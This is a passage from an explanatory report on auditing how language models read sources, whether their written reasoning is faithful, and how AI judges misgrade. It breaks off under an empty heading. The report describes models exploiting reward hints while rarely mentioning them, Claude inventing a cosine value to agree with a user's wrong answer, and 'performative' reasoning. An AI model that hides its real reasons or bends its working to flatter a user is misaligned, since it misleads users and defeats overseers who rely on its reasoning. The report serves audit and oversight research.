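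The data don't support so firm a conclusion, because after deleting a sentence about the review, Basu and Chakraborty showed the model the review again along with the remaining sentences. The model could reread "very, very slow" in the review, so it didn't need its own sentence about it. Similarly, a single sentence may seem sufficient when the review alone would have been enough. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the review, the experiment needed a control in which the model saw the review without any reasoning. Some of the models can also reason privately before they respond, so they may have worked out the answer again in hidden reasoning after sentences were deleted from the visible explanation.

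The high scores are questionable too. A film review can get only two verdicts, so a model that guessed would match its original verdict about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini matched its original verdict 2% of the time. Shuffling the sentences of its reasoning changed the verdict in 91% of cases. A competent model is unlikely to do so badly by reasoning. More probably, many of its responses to the altered prompts were empty or unreadable, and the software counted them as changed answers.

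Basu and Chakraborty had already found one error of this kind. When Claude sorted news stories by topic, their scoring software searched its responses for category names and picked up words Claude had mentioned in passing. The software reported an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After they corrected it, accuracy was 86% and necessity 3.5%, so the misreading had made Claude's reasoning look faithful. An auditor who runs this test should read a sample of the raw responses, especially where necessity is high and accuracy is low.

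Low necessity can also result from redundancy. Suppose a system advises against the drug and explains: "Patients aged 65 or over gained 0.2 points. This patient is 72. A gain of 0.2 points is too small to justify a prescription." Deleting the first sentence doesn't change the advice because the third repeats the figure, even though the first sentence is true and the advice was based on its figure.

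Redundancy could explain scores as low as GPT-5.4's, although Basu and Chakraborty reply that it can't. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing one step can affect at most one route in *k*, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They infer that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. But their bound implies that *k* is at most 1 divided by the necessity, so a score of 0.1% rules out more than 1,000 routes and is consistent with two. If a model has two routes that each reach the answer, one of which is the review in the prompt, no single deletion would ever change the answer.

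The comparison of answers with and without reasoning is more convincing. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned first, although removing any one sentence of the reasoning almost never mattered. A model may therefore depend heavily on writing out its reasoning even when no particular sentence is indispensable.

Individual sentences mattered more when the evidence conflicted. Necessity was higher in invented reviews that praised one thing and condemned another than in those with a single cue, rising from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Many documents that need an audit contain conflicting evidence, as the drug trial does. Asking a model to be more faithful had little effect. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, and necessity was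 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary prompt.

### Changing the factor that the reasoning calls decisive

If a model's answer depended on the fact its reasoning presents as decisive, changing that fact should change the answer. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a test on this basis, which compares the model's behaviour on the original prompt with its behaviour on a second prompt that differs in the decisive factor. The reasoning is faithful if it explains the difference, or lack of difference, in behaviour between the two prompts.

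The position paper that proposes this test reports no experiment with it, so there are no rates to compare with those for hints or deleted sentences. Still, this test comes closest to what an auditor wants to know, and it requires only an explanation stated in the output, not access to the model's hidden reasoning.

Suppose the system reads the full trial report and advises against the drug for the 72-year-old, explaining that patients aged 65 or over gained only 0.2 points. The auditor makes a copy of the report that changes this gain to 2.0 points and raises the average for all patients from 1.3 to about 1.9 to keep the figures consistent. This reverses the repair test by putting a false fact into a correct source. If the explanation reflects how the system reached its advice, the system should now usually recommend the drug.

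Suppose the system recommends the drug in 6 of 50 runs with the original report and 9 of 50 with the altered one. Then the figure described as decisive in the explanation made little or no difference. The auditor next restores the report and removes from the patient's file a line in which her consultant advises against new medicines. If the system now recommends the drug in 44 of 50 runs, that line was decisive, even though the explanation omitted it.

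Some explanations are too vague to fail this test. "On balance, the evidence does not favour treatment" doesn't predict what any particular change would do, so an auditor should reject it as an explanation. Other explanations can fail even if they are accurate. If the patient also takes a medicine that is dangerous in combination with the drug, there are two good reasons to advise against the drug, and changing only one leaves the advice the same. The auditor has to change both at once, as with two errors that hide each other.

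The model writes new reasoning when the prompt is altered, so the test shows whether the stated reason describes how the system generally treats such cases. It can't establish what happened in the run that produced this patient's recommendation.

### Why the measures disagree

The same test on the same data can give different results depending on how the reasoning is scored. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young took 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer in the experiment on 12 models, and scored the reasoning in three ways. A search for 38 word patterns found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. When a panel of three language models voted on the cases the search had not matched, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the cases independently and found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint.

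The overall rates conceal much larger differences between kinds of hint:

| Hint | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor suggests the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The answer appears in the file's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer comes from an improper source | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The prompt reveals how a grader will score | 80.6% | 77.7% |

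For the professor's suggestion, the word search and panel found an acknowledgment where Sonnet didn't in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only 2. Young attributes the gap to different definitions. The word search looks for any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Reasoning that opens with the professor's view and then argues for B on scientific grounds meets only the first definition. An auditor needs the stricter definition to know what the answer rested on, but a bare mention is enough to identify cases to check.

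Some of the difference may arise because the panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning, so it would have missed any later acknowledgment. Young's word-search rates for the separate kinds of hint average about 82%, but the overall rate is 74.4%, so it is also unclear how much the panel added. Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct.

The scoring method can also change which model ranks first. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the word search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 39% of hints in Anthropic's study, scored 94.8% with the word search and panel and 74.8% with Sonnet. Anthropic used different prompts and another version of the model, so the gap isn't due to scoring alone. Still, a buyer who compared two models using figures from different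 studies could easily choose the wrong one.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) question whether the hint test measures faithfulness. They argue that a model's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can hold, so reasoning that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. In a further test, they replaced this reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many of the settings, and up to 60% in one. So the reasoning often affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

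Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 samples for nearly 90% of the questions. They take this as a sign that much of the omission is incompleteness, because a model that never reported the hint wouldn't start to do so with more attempts. But most samples could still omit the hint. If each had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. Taking more samples hardly increased mentions of hints placed in metadata or conveyed by black squares beside the answers.

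The distinction between false and incomplete reasoning matters less to an auditor than to a theory of explanation, though it is a fair objection to headlines about models that hide their reasons. If the explanation leaves out the consultant's note, premise 1 is false, and checking the passages it names won't show how the note affected the answer.

### Whether unfaithful reasoning is still useful

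METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young finds support for this, since words connected with the hint appeared in about 88% of the reasoning but only 33% of the final answers. Someone who read the reasoning would have had a much better chance of noticing the hint, whether or not the text accurately described how the model decided.

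The argument applies to misreadings. An auditor who finds the sentence "the trial enrolled nobody aged 65 or over" in the reasoning has found a misreading, even if a repair test then shows that it did not affect the answer.

The argument against relying on written reasoning is that it may omit what matters. In its 2025 study, Anthropic trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a hint. Young reports that the models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anyone monitoring those models by reading their reasoning would have missed nearly every case.

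These positions are compatible if the auditor treats the reasoning as a source of leads. A misreading that appears in the text is worth investigating, but the answer may also depend on one that the text doesn't show. In their 2026 system cards, developers generally take a similar view of reasoning text, as useful evidence about a model's behaviour that has to be checked against other evidence.

### Faithful reasoning from a misread source

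A model's written reasoning can accurately describe how it reached its answer even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the system recommended the drug because the trial found that it reduced pain in adults, and gave exactly that reason. The explanation could pass every test in this section. No hidden note influenced the answer, and the recommendation would change if the sentence about adults were deleted or replaced with a finding that the drug had no effect. The recommendation would still be wrong because the result for older patients is missing.

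The planted mistake about televisions had the same structure. Once the reasoning contained 20% instead of 24%, the model chose the wrong option that followed from it, which counted as evidence of reasoning faithfulness in the experiment. Source faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness therefore need separate checks, and a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

When the reasoning misstates a passage, the auditor can find the error by comparing the two. If the model never considered the passage, as in the drug case, the reasoning contains nothing to compare. The inference can fail even when both premises are true, because checking the passages that determined an answer doesn't reveal which others should have determined it, and the auditor needs the reverse check to find those.

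### Whether reasoning improves reading

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning step by step helps models read carefully. The study gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical texts in nine languages, including extracting facts from patients' notes, classifying diagnoses and answering questions. Each model did every task twice, once when told to return only the answer and once when told to reason step by step first.

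Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. Of the 13 that improved, 10 gained less than a point. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores of some well-known models were:

| Model | Answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 |

Weaker models tended to lose more, and the loss grew with the length of the reasoning. Longer reasoning often goes with harder questions, but the gap still widened when Wu and colleagues compared both kinds of answer on the same items. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. This suggests models did worse when their reasoning departed from the text, although harder records could also explain both the larger loss and the fewer concepts mentioned.

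Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the reasoning of four models on three difficult tasks, including diagnosis. It found unsupported statements in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning and about a quarter of Llama 3.3 70B's. A clinical expert who reviewed 200 cases agreed with about 97% of o3's flags for unsupported statements, but this doesn't show how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed that models sometimes treated conditions from a patient's past as current. In such a case, an auditor would be able to see from the reasoning how the model had misread the record, but the answer would still be wrong.

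The study doesn't show that reasoning is bad for reading in general. Its prompts were deliberately plain, without worked examples or other aids. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning before they answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so for them the comparison probably measured the effect of asking for a further explanation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models had smaller losses, so the newest ones may lose nothing.

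An organisation that asks for step-by-step reasoning so that it can audit the answers may therefore get less accurate answers. It can test this by running a few hundred of its own documents through the system with and without the reasoning, and having someone who doesn't know which method produced each answer mark the answers against the source.

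## Evidence from inside the model

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, as Young's hint tests showed. An auditor with access to the model's internals could look for that influence in the model's computation instead.

A model processes each token in stages called *layers*. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, by adjusting those from the layer before, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of every possible next token. Researchers who can record or change activations may be able to tell which passage an answer drew on, and whether the model represented a fact that it left out of its answer.

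Suppose a hospital complains that its system ignored the trial's result for older patients when it wrote "reduces pain in adults". The supplier replies that the model took in the result but dropped it to keep the summary short. The summary would read the same either way, but the remedy may differ. A longer word limit might be enough if the model dropped the result for brevity, but it might only add other details if the result never influenced the summary.

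### Removing passages

*Context attribution* scores each passage of a source by how much it contributed to a statement in the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that caused a statement from passages that support it. If a model misread 0.2 as 2.0, no passage would support the 2.0, but context attribution could lead the auditor to the sentence containing 0.2.

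The method removes random sets of passages, usually sentences, and computes the probability *p* of the original statement given the remaining text. It then fits a formula that predicts this probability from which passages are present. Each passage gets a weight, which is its score. The formula adds up the weights to predict the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rather than *p* itself, because a sum of weights could fall below 0 or above 1. The fitting technique, Lasso, pushes small weights to zero. This works well when only a few passages matter, and in one example removing 32 random sets was enough for a text of 98 sentences.

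Suppose the trial report has four passages:

- A: The trial enrolled 240 patients, 70 of them aged 65 or over.
- B: In patients under 65, the drug reduced pain by 1.8 points.
- C: In patients aged 65 or over, it reduced pain by 0.2 points.
- D: Across all patients, it reduced pain by 1.3 points.

The auditor keeps different sets of passages and computes the probability that the model writes "reduces pain in adults":

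| Passages kept | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −3 |
| A, B | 12% | −2 |
| A, C | 2% | −4 |
| A, D | 73% | 1 |
| B, C | 5% | −3 |
| B, D | 88% | 2 |
| C, D | 50% | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 73% | 1 |

ContextCite would choose the sets at random. These eight sets are balanced, so each passage's weight is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. For D, that is 1 − (−3) = 4. The weights of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1.

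The statement therefore came mainly from the average for all patients. C's negative weight means the result for older patients made the statement less likely. Removing C from the full report would raise the statement's probability from 73% to 88%. So the model responded to the result, but too weakly to change what it wrote. This gives the supplier's account some support, whereas a weight of zero would have favoured the hospital's.

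Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. Removing the passages the method scored highest generally lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing passages chosen by other methods. One of these used the model's *attention weights*, which control how much the computation for one token draws on earlier tokens. It did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi.

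The researchers also planted malicious instructions in the text, and ContextCite ranked the planted passage first more than 95% of the time. The influence is subtler when a model follows a consultant's note without mentioning it, but an auditor could look for it the same way, by including the patient's file among the passages.

An attribution that uses 32 removals takes 32 more passes through the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces this computation by training a predictor once, which then uses attention weights to estimate the effect of removing a passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests smaller stand-in models, which save computing time but give attributions less faithful to those of the model under study.

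Repetition can distort the weights. A trial report may give its main result in the abstract, the results, a table and the conclusion. If D appears in four places and one is enough for the model, removing a single copy changes nothing. When each passage has an even chance of removal, a copy matters only if the other three are absent, which happens one time in eight. Each copy therefore gets a weight of 4/8, or 0.5, and B, with a weight of 1, would wrongly appear to matter more. The auditor can avoid this by removing all copies together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest holding back some removals to check whether the formula predicts their effects.

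A weight near zero may have a cause other than repetition. The fact may come from the model's training or follow from its previous sentence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may get no source because it follows from the birth year. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. If the report contains "In this group, the reduction was 0.2 points", deleting the sentence before it could make "this group" refer to the younger patients.

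### Probes

A *probe* is a small program trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the hospital, the auditor could write a few hundred trial reports, half showing a worthwhile benefit for older patients and half not. The system would summarise each report, and the probe would learn to predict which half the report came from, using the activations recorded as the summary began. If the probe then detected "no worthwhile benefit" while the model was writing "reduces pain in adults", the information about older patients would have been present in the activations when the model left it out.

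In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out when a model had settled on an answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. They trained the probes to predict the final answer from the activations up to a given point in the reasoning. For comparison, they cut the reasoning off at the same point and made the model answer. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the text so far and name the answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

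On the general-knowledge questions, the probe often predicted the answer from the start, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

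The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference of zero means both rose at the same rate.

| Model | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed its answer about as early as the probe detected it, but on easy questions the text lagged behind. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". On the general-knowledge questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the rest of the reasoning rarely improved the answer.

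Some of the gap comes from the instructions, which required Gemini to answer "N/A" if the text hadn't yet indicated an answer. It was therefore bound to trail a probe that always guessed. The probe's prediction can also change after it becomes confident. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for one option, then switched when the model's reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3.

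A negative result can also mislead. Simple probes that read the activations at a single token scored close to chance on this task, and only probes that combined activations from the whole text so far succeeded. An auditor who had tried only single-token probes would have wrongly concluded that the information was absent.

The main objection to probes is that they can detect information the model doesn't use. Boppana and colleagues show that the model could usually give its final answer when made to answer early, but they did not edit the activations to see whether the answer would change. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends such causal checks, including *activation patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another. The auditor could take activations from a run on a version of the report in which older patients gained 2.0 points, insert them into the run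 on the real report, and see whether the summary changed.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps a model took from a particular prompt to its output. To build one, researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using *features*, patterns of activity that roughly correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they compute how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. They then drop the weak connections and group related features by hand.

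Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one case, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to the 0.8 that would produce it. Anthropic describes this as a plausible-sounding argument designed to agree with the user.

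A hint test can reveal that a suggestion changed an answer, but the graph also showed where the suggestion entered the written working. The location matters because the multiplication was correct, and the false cosine was the only visible sign of the error. A model could misstate the trial's result in the same way to support a consultant's recommendation, and an auditor would need to know that the note had caused the misreading.

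The graphs trace only part of the model's computation. Anthropic's researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took hours, even for a prompt of tens of words, so applying the method to a full trial report would be impractical without much better tools.

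### Turning activations into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a quicker method that lists the words a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. For one layer, they measure how a small change in the activations there would change the final layer's activations, at that token and at later ones. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian, which gives the method its name, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens. They average it over 1,000 prompts, so that it captures what an activation tends to make the model say in general. For a new activation *h*, the scores are

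word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

where *J* is the averaged Jacobian, norm adjusts the scale, and *W* is the table the model itself uses to turn final activations into token scores. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. They repeated the experiment on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

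To check whether the spider component already contained some of the "8", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. They found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers. This suggests that the model identified the animal before computing the number of legs.

The lens can expose something a model detected but left out of its output. For example, it showed that Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading. The lens could also be relevant to summarising. *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, from The Decoder, reports that Claude lost several abilities, including summarising, when researchers suppressed the activity that the lens reads, though it still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions.

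But the lens produces a list of single tokens without showing how they relate. The hospital could not tell from the words "older", "younger", "large" and "small" which group had the small benefit. Some lists make no sense to a reader, and some of the model's processing doesn't appear in the lists at all. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for monitoring but not sufficient.

Other methods have a language model describe the activations in full sentences, which can express such relationships. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these descriptions may include things that aren't in the activations. An auditor who relied on such a description would have another AI output to check, this time against a list of numbers that no person can read directly.

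The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that controls for such experiments are hard to design and that the paper will probably never go through peer review. The criticism is mainly about the paper's implications for machine consciousness, which don't matter to an audit, but good controls do. Outside researchers can at least try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

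### What causes misreadings

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found indirect evidence that irrelevant text can make a model misread the right passage. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions from long texts, used ContextCite to find the passages behind each answer, and asked again with only those passages. The answers improved on both collections of questions. If the model's mistakes had come only from picking the wrong passages, showing it the same ones again shouldn't have helped. The improvement suggests that the model had sometimes found the right passage but misinterpreted it among the irrelevant text, though it doesn't show how often this happened.

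Similar passages can affect even a correct answer. In one of their examples, the model correctly stated that a football game's third quarter was scoreless. The most influential word, with an influence score of 14.1, was in the sentence about that quarter. The second most influential, with 7.1, was in a sentence about the first quarter, which was also scoreless. The two sentences agreed, but the same influence could cause an error when similar passages differ, as the results for the two age groups do.

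Facts a model remembers from training can also override the text it was given. This would help explain how Gemini 3 Flash could classify cancer trials from only an article's DOI. Context attribution gives no passage a high score in such cases. The J-lens may miss them too, because Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can recall a single fact without the activity the J-lens reads.

A model can draw on its activations from any earlier point in a long source, but Gurnee and colleagues estimate that only tens of concepts are active at once in the part the lens reads. The model could easily leave a result out of a summary if that result is available but not active when it writes the relevant sentence.

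What becomes active depends partly on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages with fixed-length lines. When it continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right length, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared while it was still reading. The model had the information both times but brought it into a reportable form only when asked. If medical facts work the same way, a system told in advance that the patient is 72 may be more likely to report the result for older patients than one asked for a general summary. The hospital could easily test this by putting the patient's age before the report.

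An auditor can look for the cause of a misreading without seeing any activations. Suppose a summary gives the reduction in older patients as 2.0 points instead of 0.2:

| Change to the report | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every passage that gives or implies a result for older patients | The summary still gives 2.0 | Memory, or a figure from another passage |
| Delete only passages about similar groups or drugs | The error disappears | Confusion between similar passages |
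| Keep those passages and delete unrelated text | The error disappears | Length or distraction |

Each version needs many runs, for the same reason as in a repair test. Several causes can also act together, because a long report usually contains more passages that resemble each other.

### Whether internal evidence settles a dispute

The hospital can prove that a misreading occurred without internal evidence, because the task required the result for older patients and the summary left it out. The dispute is about why the model omitted it, and asking the model afterwards what the older patients gained wouldn't resolve that. If it answered 0.2, the question itself might have prompted it to use the figure, as with the line lengths.

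A probe that detected the result during summarising would be better evidence for the supplier, but the result might still not have affected the wording. Using eight short passages, Gurnee and colleagues showed that changing a detectable concept doesn't always change the output. When Claude worked on a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the text or spot a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations made Claude call the passage French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but Claude still continued the text in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

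Defenders of probes can reply that such interventions are how to check them. In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unstated step in 90 questions and divided each probe into two parts. The part that the lens could express in words accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the other part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from altering the first part. So most of what a probe picks up may have little effect on the answer, and editing the activations can identify the part that affects it.

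This is a good reply, but an intervention that fails is hard to interpret. Another test used the same swap on four different questions about each concept. Only 76 of 192 trials gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Failures were more common where the original concept had registered only weakly in the lens, so the model may have held the information in a form that the swap didn't reach. If changing the older patients' result in the activations left the summary the same, the hospital couldn't conclude that the model hadn't used the result. If the summary did change, that would show that the model could use the result, but a strong artificial edit might have more influence than the original fact did. The auditor should also make an irrelevant edit of the same size, to see whether any disturbance changes the summary.

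Most auditors can't run these tests on the large commercial models because the developers don't release the activations. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden 'thinking' workspace*, reports that Anthropic published code for its method and a demonstration on open-weight models. This helps organisations whose systems run on such models. For other systems, an open model may not be a reliable substitute, because even the stand-in models in *AttriBoT* produced less faithful attributions.

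Context attribution requires the least access, because it needs only the probability of a chosen statement. If the supplier's interface doesn't provide this probability, the auditor can estimate it by counting how often the statement, or one with the same meaning, appears in repeated runs. In the example, 50 runs for each of the eight sets of passages would take 400 runs in total, which is feasible for a short report but not for a long one.

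The supplier could also run a probe on the auditor's behalf. But the supplier has an interest in the result, so the auditor should test the probe first. The auditor could prepare 20 trial reports, toss a coin for each to decide whether to delete the result for older patients, and ask the supplier to use only the probe's readings to identify which reports still contain it. Guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the probe can't pass this test, the auditor should give very little weight to its reading on the disputed summary.

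## Misreadings by AI judges and graders

A hospital that wants to know how often its system leaves out important results may have another language model grade a thousand summaries, because paying doctors to grade them would cost too much. This AI judge also has to read, so it can make the same kinds of errors as the system it grades.

The judge works from a marking guide and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict, usually with reasons, though these may not reflect how it reached the verdict. A program then adds the verdict to the totals.

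Suppose the summary "reduces pain in adults" should fail because it omits the result for older patients, but the hospital's records show a pass. Several faults could produce this:

| Fault | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The judge took the summary to include the result for older patients | Compare the judge's reasons with the summary |
| Bias | The judge favoured something irrelevant, such as a confident tone | Change only that feature and grade again |
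| Unclear marking guide | The guide asked for "the main results", and the judge didn't count this as one | Have two experts grade the same work separately |
| Program fault | The judge wrote "fail" and the program recorded "pass" | Compare the record with the judge's own text |

A judge can also contradict itself without misreading anything. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted for 23% of the pairs, for example when the judge gave two responses the same score but preferred one of them in the comparison. A five-point scale makes conflicts likely, because responses of different quality can both get a 4. Using a finer scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, reduced the conflicts to 15%.

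### Summaries of Korean court rulings

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests how well 13 models judge statements about Korean court cases, using 1,414 items across four tasks. In the summary task, the model receives a ruling and a candidate summary and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary is right. An annotator made the false summaries by inserting an error or removing something legally essential, and three attorneys checked the labels.

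GPT-5.4, the best model overall, was right on 93% of the items that tested for invented content but only about 58% of those that tested for omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

In one 2002 ruling, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it, and it sent the case back after rejecting the lower court's reasoning. A false summary stated that the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court, and the Korean model A.X-3.1-Light accepted it. The model answered yes to every item in the benchmark, so this answer isn't evidence that it misread the ruling, though the paper presents it as a case of hallucination.

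Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary of the same ruling that gave the right outcome but left out the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. This is better evidence, because Qwen answered yes only 52% of the time and rejected about 80% of the false statements in the benchmark. Still, the marking guide may partly explain the result. In the sample prompts for this ruling, the question is whether the summary is accurate, and a summary can be accurate without being complete. An auditor could check this by asking Qwen whether the summary includes the Supreme Court's reasons.

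An unclear question might also explain the benchmark's worst result. Models averaged only 33% accuracy when judging lists of precedents with relevant cases missing. Poor reading alone would lower accuracy to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so many models must have understood the question differently from the annotators, or answered yes too often when most of the right answers were no.

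*TriBench-Ko* tests for bias by adding a leading question, such as whether the lower court's ruling isn't more persuasive. GPT-5.4 answered 84% of these items correctly with both the neutral and the leading wording. The other 16% include items it got wrong both times, so the leading question changed its verdict on fewer than 16% of items.

### An exam for Polish adjudicators

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the Chamber's qualifying exam, which includes writing a judgment on an assigned case. The official examiners marked the three judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

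| Author of the judgment | Examiners, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Examiners, use of law out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of law out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments that the examiners failed. It also ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's and scored Bielik's only five points below the best.

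The totals for GPT-4.1 differ by 51 points, 50 of which come from the marks for use of law and analysis of the facts. The examiners found that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that the case didn't contain, and that Claude had cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4o may have misread the judgments, failed to recognize that the articles were invented, or detected the faults and marked them leniently. It gave the same 28 points to three judgments of very different quality, which looks more like leniency than three separate misreadings, but the study didn't test this.

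An auditor could test each explanation separately. To check whether GPT-4o had read the judgment correctly, the auditor could ask it to list every article that the judgment cites. To check whether it had lacked knowledge, the auditor could give it the text of the law. If it passed both tests and still gave 28 points, leniency would be the most likely cause.

Three judgments from one exam can't give an error rate, and newer models may grade better than GPT-4o. Karp and colleagues conclude that AI judges are too unreliable to assess legal work by themselves. Their results support this for GPT-4o with this prompt.

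### Letting the judge look things up

A judge that lacks a fact can search for it. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had small models (4 to 14 billion parameters) decide whether answers to general-knowledge questions were correct. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. If the probabilities behind the verdict show too much uncertainty, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. If the judge is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers used questions with known answers to set the two uncertainty thresholds, aiming to keep the share of wrong verdicts below a chosen limit.

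When up to 20% of its verdicts were allowed to be wrong, Qwen3-8B could judge only 7% of one set of answers from memory, but 82% with retrieval. At a limit of 10%, it judged only 2% of the answers, even with retrieval. The search results made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

The labels were also imperfect, because another small model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore have been labeling errors.

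Retrieval could help a judge discover that an article of Polish law doesn't exist. It wouldn't prevent the judge from misreading the work, and it would add text that the judge could also misread.

### When the program misreads the verdict

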